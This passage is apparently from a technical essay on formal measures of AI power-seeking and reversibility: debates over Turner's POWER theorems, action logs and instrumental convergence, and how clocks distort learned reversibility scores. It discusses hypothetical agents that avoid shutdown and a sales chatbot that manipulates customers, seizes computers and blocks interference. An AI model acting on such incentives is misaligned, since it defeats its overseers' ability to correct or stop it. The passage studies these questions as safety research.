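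## Does an unread action log abolish the incentive to seek power?

Under IID rewards, a growing action log gives every state the same POWER and leaves random goals evenly split between any two actions, yet the agent can do exactly what it could do without the log. Turner and a forum user called ofer argued at length about what this implies for POWER and for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

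### The blog that nobody reads

In *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, answered ofer's complaint that POWER doesn't match the ordinary idea of power. The example was a student deciding whether to start college or take a gap year. At a discount factor near 1, POWER is highest for an agent that never commits itself, but ofer thought that people don't become less powerful by paying tuition just because they can no longer choose whether to pay. Turner replied that the effect of college on POWER depends on how much the student cares about the distant future. For an impatient student, college raises POWER because it soon brings more careers within reach.

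Then ofer supposed that the student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and that the modeller includes the blog in the state. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An unread log changes neither what the agent can do in the world nor which actions best serve a goal about the world.
2. Including the log in the state makes POWER with IID rewards the same in every state.
3. A good measure of power should not change when nothing relevant to the agent's power has changed.
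4. So POWER with IID rewards is not a good measure of power, and anyone who uses POWER has to choose the reward distribution with care.

Turner called the claim about equal POWER superficially correct and objected that it required an infinite state space, which his theorems didn't cover. But ofer pointed out that a finite tree also works if its last states repeat forever, in which case the equality holds between states at the same step. The claim also requires that every state have the same number of actions and that the world be deterministic, or at least have the same pattern of randomness everywhere.

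Turner mainly objected to the conclusion that POWER is a bad formalization. He said that the example relied on "really weird modelling choices", and that a strange result in a model built to produce one doesn't support that conclusion. He expected that, across plausible models, most reward distributions would assign more POWER to the same states. In reply, ofer described a model in which the state lists the position of every atom. Different sequences of actions might always lead to different states in that model too, even though it wasn't built to produce a strange result. But ofer granted in the TurnTrout thread that IID POWER may match the ordinary idea of power well in simpler problems, including many gridworlds.

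The argument succeeds against one way of using POWER, which is to draw an independent reward for each state in whatever model someone has written down. This treats two states as unrelated outcomes even if they differ only in a blog post. But the definition of POWER accepts any bounded distribution of reward functions, as Turner pointed out, and with lifted rewards the unread blog makes no difference to POWER.

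### Who chooses the states?

Turner wrote a short post in response to the blog example. Several people had told him that his results depended on subjective modelling decisions, and he had once thought so himself. He now argued that the agent's construction and the task determine the model. A trained policy takes in observations and outputs actions, each in some format. Once engineers have fixed both formats, the real behaviour of the environment determines which observation follows which action. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, the result is an MDP, and modellers can't choose a different one.

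Turner's example was the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. If death leads to a single "game over" state, most reward functions favour staying alive when γ is near 1. A critic might say that "game over" is really an enormous number of different states, in which case most reward functions would favour dying. He replied that this claim about the agent's observations is testable and false.

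The effect of splitting a state also depends on whether the agent can choose among the copies. In the branching world from the previous section, going down leads to one dead end and going right leads to a choice of three. As γ approaches 1, going down is optimal for 1/4 of random goals. If the lower dead end were k states and the agent could choose among them, that share would rise to k/(k + 3), which is nearly 1 for a million copies. If the copy were instead picked at random, the agent would expect the average of k random rewards, which is close to 1/2 for large k. Going down would then be optimal only when all three rewards on the right are below about 1/2, which is true for about 1/8 of goals. Splitting a state can therefore raise or lower the share of goals for which going there is optimal, so a critic who proposes hidden copies also has to explain how the agent could control which one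 it reaches.

Adam Shimi, who had commented on drafts of Turner's work, accepted that the formats fix the model but said choosing the formats is itself the subjective decision. He proposed a version of Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. The start leads to two dead ends, which have the same POWER and are each optimal for half of all random goals, so avoiding the ghost no longer counts as seeking power.

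Shimi thought a model should be simple enough to use but detailed enough for an agent to perform well with it. He considered his three-state game too simple for good performance and ofer's blog too complicated to use. He expected the acceptable models between these extremes to mostly agree about power-seeking. That is plausible for hand-built models of a game, but simplicity doesn't always rule out keeping a record. A language model, for example, needs all the text so far.

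Shimi also worried that one might have to run an optimal agent to discover which model was correct, which would defeat the purpose if the agent was dangerous. Turner answered that the dynamics and the two formats are enough, without running an agent. He also denied that any one architecture was correct. To predict what future agents will do, he would consider the formats engineers might supply, assign to each the goals people would probably give such an agent, and apply his theorems. He found it plausible that the choice of format would make little difference in practice, but did not claim to have shown it.

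That procedure answers the charge of subjectivity, but leaves the problem of how to assign goals. Suppose two cleaning robots have the same body and task, but one also receives a log of its own commands as input. Turner's test correctly assigns them different MDPs. With IID rewards in each, the robot with the log has equal POWER in every state and the other doesn't, although both can clean, break or unplug the same things. The difference disappears if their builders give both robots goals about the rooms. Inspecting the input format shows whether a robot could have a goal about its log, but not whether it is likely to have one.

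Fixing the model also doesn't guarantee that a theorem applies to it. In another exchange, ofer considered a Pac-Man game with a ghost that moves at random. If dying ends the game at once, the agent can reach one particular final state with certainty. If it survives the next move, no policy can guarantee any particular final state, because the ghost's position is part of the state. The symmetry theorems require a relabelling of states that turns the certain outcome into one of the uncertain ones, and no such relabelling exists. Random goals may still favour survival in that game, but the theorems don't show that they do.

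### The chatbot after the customer has left

A more realistic example, from ofer, is a sales chatbot. Each conversation with a customer is one episode, and the state is all the text the two have written. If the chatbot can keep adding messages after the customer closes the browser window, and the state includes them, IID POWER is constant. Turner agreed but saw no problem, because he could find no action that most goals would favour in such a model.

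The result holds if the text so far determines the customer's reply. But suppose that the chatbot always has two possible messages, that the customer gives one of two equally likely replies to each, and that γ is near 0. Then, by the calculation in the previous section, POWER is 37/60 while the customer is replying. After the customer leaves, each message leads to one known text and POWER is 2/3, so by this measure the chatbot has slightly more power when nobody is reading.

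If the transcript stops when the customer leaves, the final text becomes a state the chatbot cannot leave. When γ is near 1 and the customer is predictable, most random goals then favour messages that keep the customer talking, since they leave more final texts available. So whether the theory predicts that a chatbot will try to prolong conversations depends on whether the modeller records messages sent after the customer leaves.

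Turner and ofer then discussed what the chatbot would do if its reward were the money the customer pays. An optimal chatbot might send text that manipulates the customer, takes over computers and prevents people from interfering. Turner accepted that an optimal policy for that reward could be complicated, but he took instrumental convergence to be a claim about most reward functions, and this was only one. He also offered what he called a knock-down argument. Suppose that the agent's text appears in the world whatever else happens, and that each sequence of texts leads to a different state. Then the state graph has the same shape as that of an agent that only writes a string in slot 1, then a string in slot 2, and so on. Renaming the states doesn't change what optimal policies tend to do, so if most goals favoured taking over the world in one model, most goals would have to favour certain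 strings in the other, which is absurd.

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding, for which ofer took the blame. ofer meant the state in the example to be the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, not just the chatbot's text, which appears in that world as if by magic. Turner's argument applies to this case too, because the two graphs still have the same shape.

The argument is valid for goals drawn without regard to what the states represent. To compare the two models under any other distribution, one has to relabel the goals along with the states. "Make the customer pay as much as possible" would become a preference for a long and apparently patternless list of strings. If that goal is common among sales chatbots, its counterpart has to be equally common in the slot model, so it is no longer absurd that an optimal agent there would tend to write certain strings. The argument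 therefore shows that the graph alone creates no tendency towards takeover here, but it leaves open whether the goals people give to chatbots create one.

### A log that outlives the agent

An action log seems no more special than any other object in a complicated environment. If a robot works in a room with a security camera and the state includes the video, the video records the robot's actions as well as a log would.

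Turner replied that the log supernaturally writes the agent's actions into the world and keeps recording its choices even after someone has blown it up. A dead agent can't influence what a camera sees, so with a camera the usual reasons to avoid death apply. The calculations for the two-room world support him. A camera there works like a state history, since it films the effects of actions. With γ near 1, almost no random goals favour switching off at once with a camera, compared with a third under an action log.

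To avoid the supernatural element, ofer replaced death with confinement. Suppose the robot is in a closed box that takes up a tiny part of the environment. It can move around inside but affect nothing outside, which ofer considered functionally equivalent to death. If the state includes the robot's movements, the tree keeps branching. Similarly, a prisoner who scratches one of three marks on a cell wall each day could produce any of 59,049 different walls after 10 days, as many as the sequences of choices open to a free person with three options a day. If every complete arrangement of the world gets its own random reward, the prisoner can do as well as the free person. Turner's reply about destroyed agents doesn't cover this case, because confinement involves nothing supernatural. He would have to say that a prisoner is as able as anyone to satisfy a random goal, and that random goals are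 a poor guide to what people mean by power.

In ofer's view, a log that makes up a tiny fraction of the environment shouldn't affect the properties of most objectives. Turner answered that structure matters, not size. Turner is right about IID rewards, because changing a single log entry gives a new, independent reward. But ofer's intuition is more reasonable for the goals people actually have, because few of them depend on one arbitrary log entry.

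In the last version of the argument, ofer claimed that in a deterministic, time-reversible world, one could infer the complete history of actions from any state, except where several actions have the same effect. Turner later similarly remarked that time-reversible dynamics roughly amount to keeping an action log, but only if the agent can see the whole state. But as the ring of cells in an earlier section showed, reversible laws don't preserve a record of free choices unless traces of those choices persist.

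The exception for actions with the same effect matters more for shutdown. If an agent's motors and computer no longer work, "go left" and "go right" produce the same motion of the atoms, so the agent's future doesn't branch. Reversible physics may therefore erase the difference in POWER between a free robot and a robot in a box, but not between a working robot and a destroyed one. The atom-level chatbot's future still branches only because its text continues to appear even if nothing in the world is producing it.

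All these trees also assume that the agent has the same number of actions everywhere, which a dead agent arguably doesn't. In chess, the number of legal moves varies with the position, so a log of moves doesn't make all positions equal. A reader of Turner's work described an experiment in which a chess program gave random scores to positions and played against copies of itself that searched to different depths. The deeper searchers consistently won. With random scores, the best score is more likely to lie in a branch with more positions, so the program tended to choose moves that left it with more legal moves later, which is useful in real chess. The report is second-hand, but it shows how random goals can favour keeping options open even when different sequences of moves count as different outcomes.

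### Any policy maximises some function of histories

Turner explained the disappearance of instrumental convergence in the logged model with a construction by Rohin Shah, one of his co-authors. Take any policy at all, and define a utility function over histories of observations and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets the maximum of 1 at every step, so the policy maximises utility. This argument applies to a robot that constantly twitches and to an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

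In the two-room world, suppose the policy is to go from room 1 to room 2, come back, switch off, and then choose "go to room 1" forever, to no effect. Over 10 steps it earns 10 points, and any departure from it loses at least one point. A lifted reward function could make this policy optimal only in a tie with other policies. The agent goes to room 2 on its first visit to room 1 and switches off on its second, but under a lifted reward with an endless horizon, the same actions are optimal on both visits. A lifted reward also can't distinguish between ineffective actions once the agent is off.

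Turner argued that goals over action logs are so expressive that it is easy to reward any sequence of actions, including sequences that serve no further purpose. ofer replied that a constant reward function also gives no reason to seek power, with or without a log. Turner agreed, but said that there are more ways to avoid power-seeking incentives with a log than without one. He challenged ofer to write a reward function on the ordinary states of Pac-Man that, with γ near 1, makes an optimal player begin by circling the level anticlockwise. He said that such functions exist but seem harder to specify.

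Shah was instead responding to people who had inferred, from the theorems linking coherent preferences to maximising expected utility, that advanced AI systems would pursue goals in a recognisable way. That inference needs a further premise about what the utility function depends on, because every policy maximises some utility function over histories. In a reply, the research organisation AI Impacts argues that the theorems still matter because a system that moves towards maximising expected utility becomes more likely to behave in some ways than in others, even if every kind of behaviour remains logically possible.

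Whether an unread action log abolishes the incentive to seek power depends on the utility functions the agent might have. If they are random functions over histories that include actions, then in a deterministic world no first action is more likely than another, and the reply to Shah's argument fails. The reply works if the functions mostly concern outcomes. Another critic of Shah's argument gave a reason to expect that they do. Training usually grades a system on later results, so a system that runs in circles does badly, and a preference for running in circles is unlikely to survive training. This seems right for training that rewards results, but it doesn't follow from coherence.

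### Which goals should count?

By this stage Turner and ofer agreed about most of the facts. POWER with IID rewards is constant on a regular tree. Random goals over a running action log have no common tendency. If the goals instead come from the original model and don't depend on the log, the same actions remain optimal, and a tendency to avoid shutdown persists. Turner also said that the goals people might give an agent are highly structured, so he still expected instrumental convergence in practice.

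They disagreed about what the thesis means. Turner took it to mean that most objectives in a given model favour a certain kind of action. He accepted that the thesis is false for a model with a running log if the objectives are all the functions on its states. But ofer found it absurd that attaching an idle logger to a world could make the thesis inapplicable there. He preferred Nick Bostrom's informal version, which refers to a wide range of final goals and situations, and suggested weighting each goal by the probability of meeting an AI system that pursues it.

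A mixture of goals shows how much depends on this. In the branching world with a growing log and γ near 1, going right is optimal for 3/4 of random goals about places, and for 1/2 of random goals about logged states. Suppose that a fraction q of likely goals are of the first sort and the rest are of the second. The share that favours going right is

(3/4) · q + (1/2) · (1 − q) = 1/2 + q/4.

It is 52.5 per cent if q is 0.1 and 72.5 per cent if q is 0.9. Neither the state graph nor the input format specifies q.

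To estimate which goals are likely, ofer proposed a simplicity prior. One version gives a goal a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its shortest description in bits. Turner had no objection in principle, since POWER can use any distribution over goals, but he doubted that this one would have the effect ofer wanted. "Choose 'switch off' at every step" is a goal about the log, and its description is very short. In response, ofer argued that simple goals about the log are rare among all goals about the log. They are, but the prior gives complicated goals little weight anyway, so the relevant comparison is between the total weight of simple goals about the log and that of simple goals about the world. The result depends on the language used for the descriptions.

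The symmetry theorems don't settle the matter either. When a reader asked whether Turner's later results would survive a simplicity prior, Shah at first thought that they would. For every goal that doesn't favour power, the theorems provide N shuffled versions that do, and a shuffled version is only slightly harder to describe. But ofer found an error. To pick out one of the N versions takes about log₂ N extra bits, which divides its weight by N. If a further c bits describe how to do the shuffling, all N versions together are guaranteed only

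N · 2^(−(L + c + log₂ N)) = 2^(−c) · 2^(−L),

or 2^(−c) times the weight of the original goal. The shuffling program has to contain a description of the environment, so ofer put c at well over 100 bits, which makes the guarantee worthless. The versions that favour power might still have more weight in total, but the argument doesn't show it. Shah withdrew the claim.

The same reasoning weakens the opposite result, that goals over logs are evenly split. That result relies on swapping the logs that begin with one action for those that begin with another, and this swap is easy to describe. If the swap adds at most c bits to the description of any goal, the total weight of the goals that favour one action can't exceed 2^c times the weight of those that favour the other. Even a 10-bit swap allows a ratio of 1,024 to 1. A simple goal such as "be in room 2" becomes more complicated after the swap,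 so weighting goals by simplicity can still strongly favour one action in a model where counting them equally favours neither. Turner, however, thought that simplicity would change the results for goals over action histories in degree but not in kind, because a fairly short program can reward any given action at any given step. Neither of them calculated the balance for a particular language and environment.

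Philosophers have since raised a related objection without discussing logs. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) presents Turner's model with rewards attached to the agent's current state, and explains that the agent prefers survival because shutdown is a state that leads only to itself. A log that keeps running removes every such state. In the abstract of their paper, Turner and colleagues tie the result to symmetries found in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed. Both accounts therefore depend on representing shutdown as a loss of possible futures.

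One of Thorstad's complaints is that the theorems count reward functions as if nobody had used any judgement in choosing one, when we want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make. This supports ofer's view that counting all formal goals answers the wrong question, but not ofer's expectation that likely goals would still lead to power-seeking, for which Thorstad demands a separate argument. He also cites a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that, with few assumptions about designers, agents are likely to pursue only a handful of common aims, including keeping their options open. If the options are complete logs, a running log undermines even this aim, because every action leaves the same number of them open.

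In May 2023 Turner added a note to his post about goals over histories. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but thought the post practically irrelevant to AI alignment, because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. On that view, neither a count of reward functions nor a simplicity prior over them describes what a trained system will try to do. Predicting that would require studying what training produces, including whether a system with a log in its input comes to care about the log.

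## Learned measures of reversibility when a clock is visible

Calculating any of the measures so far requires knowing the states and the transition probabilities. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen knows neither, but it can record what happens and in what order. Two methods estimate reversibility from such recordings. If vases in the recordings go from whole to broken and never back, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. But the reading on a step counter also changes in only one direction, and the order of events alone isn't enough to distinguish the counter from the vase.

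### A function that increases with time

In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues train a neural network, h, that assigns a number to each state. They choose h to maximise

E[h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)] − λ · E[(h(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ))²],

where the averages run over the recorded transitions. The first term rewards h for increasing with time, and the second, a regulariser with weight λ, keeps the increases from growing without limit. In some experiments they replace the second term with weight decay, which keeps the network's internal weights small. The score of a transition is the increase in h,

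η(s → s′) = h(s′) − h(s).

If the agent goes from s to s′ as often as it goes back, the increases cancel and the score is about zero. If it only goes one way, the score is positive.

The recordings come from an agent that acts at random, so that h reflects the environment rather than one agent's skills. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese craft of repairing pottery. In recordings of an expert, vases go from broken to whole, so an h learned from them would represent repair as the natural direction of time.

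In one experiment, the agent moved around a 7 × 7 grid and destroyed any vase in a cell it entered. After training on 4,096 random walks of 128 steps each, h stayed level while the agent moved through empty cells but jumped each time a vase broke. The jumps were roughly equal, so h in effect counted broken vases. In Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. In a simulated valley, h was highest when a car with friction had come to rest at the bottom. Without friction, h was nearly constant, because the car's motion looks equally natural forwards and backwards.

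Rahaman and colleagues discourage irreversible actions by subtracting β · max(η, 0) from the task reward. In the vase world, they instead gave a goal-seeking agent a fixed penalty of 4 for any transition whose score reached a threshold. Over 100 test episodes at each stage of training, this agent broke fewer vases than one without the penalty, but it reached its goal less often.

### Which observation came first?

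In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) instead train a neural network classifier to predict which of two observations from the same trajectory, presented in random order, came first. The reversibility score of a transition from s to s′ is the estimated probability that s comes after s′ when both occur in the same trajectory. It is close to 0 if s always comes first and 1/2 if both orders are equally common.

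The score can mislead, particularly by making a reversible change look irreversible. If s sometimes comes after s′ in the recordings, the agent must have had a way back, but if s never does, the agent may still have had one that it didn't use.

The paper uses the score for exploration and for control. In exploration, the agent receives a penalty when the classifier gives a high enough probability that the new observation comes after the old one. In control, a filter rejects any action whose score is below a threshold, and the agent has to choose another. The results are early and come from small problems. An agent trained with only the exploration penalty, and no task reward, learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. In a grid world called Turf, where the agent spoils any grass it walks on, an agent with the penalty learned to keep to the stone path. Grinsztajn and colleagues also report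 learning controllers for their synthetic tasks that never failed and had no side effects.

### Perfect learners with a step counter

The effect of a step counter on a perfect learner follows from the two definitions, without an experiment. For a transition that increases h by δ, the objective is δ − λδ². Its largest possible value is 1/(4λ), at δ = 1/(2λ). If the state includes the time t, the function

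h(s, t) = t/(2λ)

reaches this maximum on every transition. No other function does better, and any function that does equally well must also increase by 1/(2λ) at every recorded step. Rahaman and colleagues solve a similar case by hand, a chain of four states that the agent can only pass through in order. One solution with a squared-change penalty is proportional to −3/2, −1/2, 1/2 and 3/2, which are evenly spaced. A step counter turns every trajectory into such a chain.

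A perfect classifier can order every pair of observations correctly by comparing their counter readings, so it assigns probability 0 to the reverse order for every transition. The table gives both scores for the two-room world, with random actions and a randomly chosen starting room.

| Transition | Increase in h, no clock | Increase in h, with clock | Classifier's score, no clock | Classifier's score, with clock |
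|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in a room | 0 | 1/(2λ) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Change rooms | 0 | 1/(2λ) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Switch off | 1/(2λ) | 1/(2λ) | 0 | 0 |
| Stay off | 0 | 1/(2λ) | 1/2 | 0 |

The clock doesn't change either method's score for switching off, but it makes every other transition look just as irreversible. A state history or an action log can have the same effect, since its length gives the time.

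Both penalties are then constant, like an exact unreachability penalty with the starting state as its baseline. In the pole-balancing task without a reward, the agent would minimize its total penalty by dropping the pole immediately, because the episode ends when the pole falls. The control filter would reject every action.

A different regulariser doesn't necessarily help. Rahaman and colleagues also analyse a penalty on the squared size of h itself. Under this penalty, the best h for each state is proportional to the probability of ending there minus the probability of starting there. With a clock, an agent can start only in states with t = 0 and end only in states with the final timestamp. At all other times h is 0, so breaking a vase in the middle of an episode and standing still both score 0 under this penalty.

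Limiting the number of steps between paired observations doesn't prevent the classifier from ordering them by a step counter, because even consecutive observations have different counter values. Grinsztajn and colleagues limit this spacing, and their results in Sokoban were the same with a limit of 15 steps as with limits of up to 120. But the observations they describe contain no step counter, and they didn't test adding one.

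### A measured effect of a clock

Rahaman and colleagues ran such a test by giving the network in the vase world an extra 7 × 7 image in which every pixel had the value t/128, so the whole image brightened slightly at each step. They report that h "latches on to the clock signal". The score of every transition rose by a constant, but most of the jumps for broken vases remained visible. When they instead added an image of random noise, the scores became noisier but the jumps stayed clear. They concluded that the method might be vulnerable to misleading signals that change with time.

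So the clock distorted the scores without making them all equal. One likely reason is that they trained the vase network with weight decay, not with the penalty on squared changes. The difference is easiest to see in a simple linear model,

h = a · (vases broken) + b · (clock reading).

Suppose that the clock reading rises by c per step, that the agent breaks v vases per step on average, and that the regulariser is (μ/2)(a² + b²), which limits the size of the two weights. The average increase in h is av + bc, so the best weights are a = v/μ and b = c/μ. Every step then scores c²/μ, and breaking a vase adds v/μ. The clock raises all the scores by a constant and doesn't change the jumps, as in the experiment. With the penalty on squared changes, the best solution is a = 0, and the jumps vanish. A real network isn't linear, so this explains the result only roughly, but it suggests that the Sokoban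 network, which Rahaman and colleagues trained with the squared-change penalty, would be more vulnerable to a clock than the vase network was.

Even a constant increase in the scores can change behaviour. If it pushed every transition in the vase world over the threshold, the agent would have a reason to hurry, even if that meant breaking vases. Subtracting a running average of recent scores would remove the constant and recover the jumps in score. But if all the scores are equal, subtracting the average makes them all zero.

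Some other learned signals reward an agent for curiosity when it fails to predict what happens next, so unpredictable noise, such as television static, can mislead them. Rahaman and colleagues pointed out in *ICLR Rebuttals*, their replies to conference reviewers, that these methods cope well with signals that change regularly over time, because a good model learns to predict them. Their own method tends to handle noise well but have trouble with regular change.

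### Batteries, scores and drying tomatoes

A designer can remove a step counter from the observations, but other clocks are part of the environment. One of Rahaman and colleagues' environments is a grid of 49 tomato plants. The agent waters whichever plant it stands on, and every other plant loses 2 per cent of its maximum moisture per step. The network receives each plant's moisture as input. Rahaman and colleagues recognised that this signal might distract the network, and kept the signal to make the task harder.

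The moisture readings contain an exact clock for the first 50 steps. A plant that the agent has never watered loses 2 per cent at every step, so the driest plant's moisture shows how many steps have passed. An agent moving at random will almost certainly leave at least one plant unwatered for that long. The penalty in this experiment is on squared changes, with λ = 0.5. A perfect learner would therefore use the driest plant's moisture to increase h by exactly 1 at each of these steps, whatever the agent watered.

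The trained network's h instead increased as the plants dried and fell when the agent watered one, by an amount that correlated strongly with the moisture the plant gained. Subtracting a running average and reversing the sign gave Rahaman and colleagues a useful reward for watering. A clock in the observations therefore doesn't ruin the scores unless the network learns to read it, and taking the minimum of 49 readings is harder than reading the brightness of a uniform image.

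Coarser clocks distort the measure less. Suppose a battery gauge drops by one bar every 100 steps. The reading stays the same in 99 transitions out of 100, so a perfect classifier must judge those transitions by the rest of the observation. Whatever the agent does at the hundredth step looks irreversible. Limiting the spacing between paired observations may help an imperfect classifier. If all spacings up to the limit are equally common, the gauge changes in about 8 per cent of pairs with a limit of 15 steps, and in about 59 per cent with a limit of 120. The gauge is therefore less useful to the network during training with the shorter limit.

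Unlike a step counter, a battery gauge also shows something that matters to the agent. If there is no charger, losing charge really does reduce the agent's options. If there is one, and the agent sometimes uses it in the recordings, the gauge both rises and falls, so it no longer works as a clock. If a game displays a score that never falls, gaining a point always looks irreversible, so a penalty on irreversible transitions would discourage the agent from playing well.

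### Labels, counts and learned distances

Later work has moved away from temporal order, though not because of clocks. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the classifier because it learns only from the agent's own trajectories. If the agent behaves almost the same way every time, the classifier may label reversible transitions as irreversible. The paper also objects to using one threshold for every situation and to the lack of a way to undo a bad move. Its replacement estimates from experience how often the agent returns to an earlier state within K steps, and adds a rollback operation. This estimate avoids some of the classifier's errors, but if the states it compares include a step counter, the agent never returns to an earlier state and every estimate is 0.

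*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier on states labelled as reversible or irreversible. Irreversible states include those where an object has fallen off a table or a simulated cheetah has flipped over. An agent that enters an irreversible state stays stuck until someone intervenes, so the label changes at most once in each trajectory. Binary search can find that change in a 1,000-step trajectory with about 10 labels. A clock doesn't affect the labels if the labeller ignores it. The classifier might still use the clock as a shortcut, because irreversible states tend to come later in a trajectory, but it would then misclassify labelled states from trajectories where the agent got stuck early or not at all.

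Labels also make it possible to test whether a network can detect irreversibility in images. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, uses an oracle to determine which states the robot can recover from. Direct answers from the vision-language model Qwen2-VL had almost no predictive power. A linear model that used the network's internal features was highly accurate, but visual detectors of this kind didn't transfer to structurally different tasks.

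Other methods learn temporal distances, which estimate how many steps separate two observations. Rahaman and colleagues describe an earlier network by Savinov and colleagues that predicts whether two observations are within a certain number of steps of each other and treats states that are hard to reach from the current one as novel. If the observations include a step counter, such a network could make this prediction by subtracting one reading from the other. Anything the agent saw long enough ago would then count as far away, even if the agent had stayed in the same room.

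Networks of this kind do learn shortcuts. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) studies a standard method that learns to match observations from the same trajectory. In Sokoban, the method quickly reached near-perfect accuracy by relying on the walls, which identify the puzzle but don't show progress in solving it. The paper's remedy is to also train the network to distinguish between observations from the same trajectory, which all have the same walls. This would not stop a network from using a clock, because the clock reading differs between any two observations in a trajectory.

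The usual checks wouldn't reveal that problem. To evaluate its method on recordings of robots, the same paper measures how well the predicted distance to the end of a trajectory tracks the time step. A network that only read a clock would get a perfect result. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) similarly compares learned distances with the number of steps between recorded observations, and finds that the relation varies across six additional tasks. If the observations contained a readable clock, even a close match would not have shown that the network had learned how to get from one state to another.

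## Leaving the clock or the log out of what is counted

The simplest repair is to leave clocks and logs out of what the measure counts. A modeller who writes down the states by hand usually knows which variables these are, but methods that learn from recordings can pick up a clock without anyone noticing. The repair works well if the omitted variable doesn't affect what the agent can do. If it does, the variable has to stay in the model even though nobody wants to count it.

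### Projecting onto the base state

A projection is a function φ that keeps some variables of a state and drops the others. If m is a timestamp, history or log, the projection onto the base state is

φ(s, m) = s.

Measuring the reachability of projected states corrects the distortion. An agent that has moved from (room 1, 0) to (room 2, 1) can never return to (room 1, 0), but one step later it can be in (room 1, 2), which has the same projection. The reachability of room 1 is therefore γ, as in the base model. No state that follows (off, 1) projects to a room, so the reachability of every room from (off, 1) is 0.

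The table compares an agent's scores in the two-room world with its action log counted and with it left out. The baseline is room 1, 10 steps remain, and the first two rows use no discounting.

| Measure | Room 2, log counted | Off, log counted | Room 2, log dropped | Off, log dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Option count | 88,572 | 88,572 | 3 | 1 |
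| Empowerment | 15.85 bits | 15.85 bits | 1.585 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER | 0.88 | 0.88 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The POWER figures are for an endless run with γ near 1. Dropping the log means drawing one reward per base state. The last two columns show the base model's scores.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the augmented states different weights. This would not have the same effect as leaving out the clock, because (room 1, 5) and (room 1, 6) would still be separate targets. An agent that waited in room 1 would still become unable to reach (room 1, 5), however small that state's weight.

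### A door that locks at step 5

Projection brings back the scores of the base model. Deleting the clock from the model instead is safe if the clock is idle, because this preserves the transition probabilities, but not if the rules of the world change with time.

Suppose a yard, a hall and a store lie in a row. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring place. The door between the hall and the store locks at step 5, so the agent can go through it at step 4 or earlier, and any later attempt leaves the agent where it was.

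In a model without a clock, "hall" is a single state, and the action "go to the store" needs a single probability of success. If that probability is 1, the store is always reachable, and if it is 0, the store is never reachable. Estimating the probability from data doesn't help. If the recordings contain equally many attempts at each step from 0 to 9, half succeed, so the fitted model has a door that opens half the time. An agent in that model can keep trying until it gets through. The store's reachability from the hall is then 1 without discounting and γ/(2 − γ), or about 0.82, at γ = 0.9. The true values at γ = 0.9 are 0.9 before the door locks and 0 afterwards.

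### Full starting states and clock-free targets

The way out is to keep the clock in the state from which the agent starts and drop it only from the target. A target is then a set G of augmented states, and its reachability from an augmented state x is

R(x; G) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps until the agent is first in any member of G. The policies can use the full state, including the time. For the store, G contains (store, 0), (store, 1), (store, 2) and so on. If x is in G, the reachability is 1. This is Krakovna and colleagues' definition with a set in place of a single state, and the same step-by-step calculation works. Applying the definition to the locking door is a derivation, not a published result. At γ = 0.9 the values are:

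| Step | Yard to store | Hall to store | Store to hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 or later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent in the yard needs a step to reach the door, so it loses access to the store one step before an agent in the hall does.

A set of states can be more reachable than any of its members. Suppose a lighthouse flashes once, at step 3 or step 4 with equal probability, and the agent waits at a window. It will certainly see the flash, but the probability of seeing it at any particular step is at most 1/2. Adding the probabilities for the separate steps can overcount, since an agent that stayed in a room for 10 steps would get a total of 10.

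The unreachability penalty uses the baseline as a target, so the baseline's timestamp must be removed. Relative reachability uses the baseline as a starting point, so the baseline keeps its timestamp and only the places being compared lose theirs. Suppose the baseline is the hall, the agent is in the store and there is no discounting. At step 4 the agent can still reach all three places, so the relative reachability penalty is 0. At step 5 it can no longer reach the hall or the yard, and the penalty is 2/3. If the modeller had deleted the clock and treated the door as always open, the penalty would have been 0 at both steps.

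The same change works for the other measures. When the door locks, an agent in the hall can reach 2 places instead of 3, and an agent in the store can reach 1 instead of 3. With one random reward per place and γ near 1, POWER falls from 3/4 to 2/3 in the hall and from 3/4 to 1/2 in the store.

Clock-free targets also fix relative reachability for the agent that has to shuttle between two cells. It can reach both cells from either one, so it no longer appears to have lost everything. But clock-free targets bring back a fault that timestamps had removed. An agent forced through 10 cells of a one-way corridor again has a higher option count than an agent that can move freely between two rooms, although the first agent cannot choose where it goes.

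### Measures with explicit goals

A recent measure of human power uses nearly the same formula. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want a robot to preserve people's power without knowing or guessing their actual goals. They start from a set of possible goals, each of which is a set of states, and ask how well a person could attain each one. The person's capability to attain goal g is 1 in any state that belongs to g and 0 in a terminal state outside it. In any other state s,

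C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)],

where s′ is the next state. The starting state is complete, and g can include a room at every possible time. The main difference from reachability is that the average depends on a model of how someone with that goal would behave, mistakes included, and not on the best possible policy. The theory assumes a finite world model without loops, so it already applies to models in which no state can recur.

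Heitzig and Potham then combine the capabilities into a single score,

log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

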